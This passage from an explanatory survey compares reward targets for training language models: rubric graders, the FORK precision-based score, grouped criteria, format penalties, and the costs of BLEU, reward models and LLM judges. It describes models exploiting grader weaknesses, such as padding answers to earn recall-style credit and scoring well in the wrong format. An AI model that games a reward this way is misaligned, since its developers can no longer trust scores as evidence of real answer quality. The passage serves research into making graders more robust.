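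About a fifth of the undeserved credits in the study went to answers that were merely on the right topic. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in embedding metrics in 2016. Another third went to answers that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

Training with a strong grader can still make answers worse in some respects. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges without them preferred the original, because training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, attribute this to the balance of criteria in the same dataset, where about 90% require something to be present and only 9% require something to be absent. The reward therefore acts like recall, much as it did for the critiques that grew too long, and the model gains by adding material.

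The proposed remedy, FORK, combines the rubric score with precision in an F-score. Precision is the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. To decide which sentences are necessary, FORK divides one unit of credit per criterion among the sentences that address it. A sentence that alone meets a criterion gets the whole unit, but four sentences that repeat the same point get a quarter each and may fall below the threshold for being necessary, which lowers precision.

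With the usual rubric reward, the trained medical model beat its untrained version in only 10.6% of comparisons. With FORK it won 68.0%, and its answers were 2.6 times shorter. GPT-5.4 judged these comparisons without seeing the rubrics.

Form still has little effect on a FORK score. FORK discards greetings, headers and transitions before measuring precision, so an unnecessary header doesn't lower the score. Because the score is a weighted sum, an answer in the wrong form can also make up the lost points on other criteria. Suppose the rubric for the router prompt has five equally weighted criteria: one format only, restart the router, update the firmware, request a replacement, and be polite. A polite email requesting a replacement meets three of them. The mixed answer meets all but the first, so it scores higher, four to three.

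*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this problem and groups criteria so that an answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. In the router example, pairing the format criterion with each of the other four gives the mixed answer a score of zero, so the email scores higher. Pairing it with only one isn't enough, because the mixed answer still gets credit for the remaining three.

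A separate check can also enforce a requirement outside the rubric. *EvoRubric* (2026) gives malformed outputs a format reward of −2 and penalises outputs that are too long. Such rules can't check a dialogue act or an emotion, so those require a classifier or an LLM. To test that classifier or LLM, a developer could adapt a method from *MetaRubric* (2026), which removes the evidence that a criterion requires and examines whether the answer still gets credit. For example, the developer could turn a required question into a statement and see whether the score falls.

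### How the three targets compare

| Target | What it can detect | What it tends to overvalue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity metric | Closeness to a reference, including form if the reference has the right one and the metric registers it | Familiar wording; in MBR, answers that partly resemble every sample | Very fast, but needs references or many samples |
| Reward model | Whether the answer suits the request, as far as its training pairs show this | Length, bold text and lists | Slower, and needs preference data for training |
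| LLM judge | Whether the answer suits the request, a reference or a rubric | Bold text, emoji and links; extra material if the rubric measures only coverage | Usually the slowest, especially if it explains each score or compares every pair |

In *BLEUBERI*'s measurements, BLEU took 0.0008 seconds to score an answer, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 0.039 seconds. Collecting reference answers from Claude for 50,000 prompts cost $237, or about half a cent per prompt.

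The targets have different weaknesses, and averaging BLEU with a reward model matched human choices more often than using either alone. As a training reward, however, the combination gave an average benchmark score of 43.9, compared with 45.3 for BLEU and 44.1 for the reward model. Each run used only 1,000 prompts, so differences this small may be noise.
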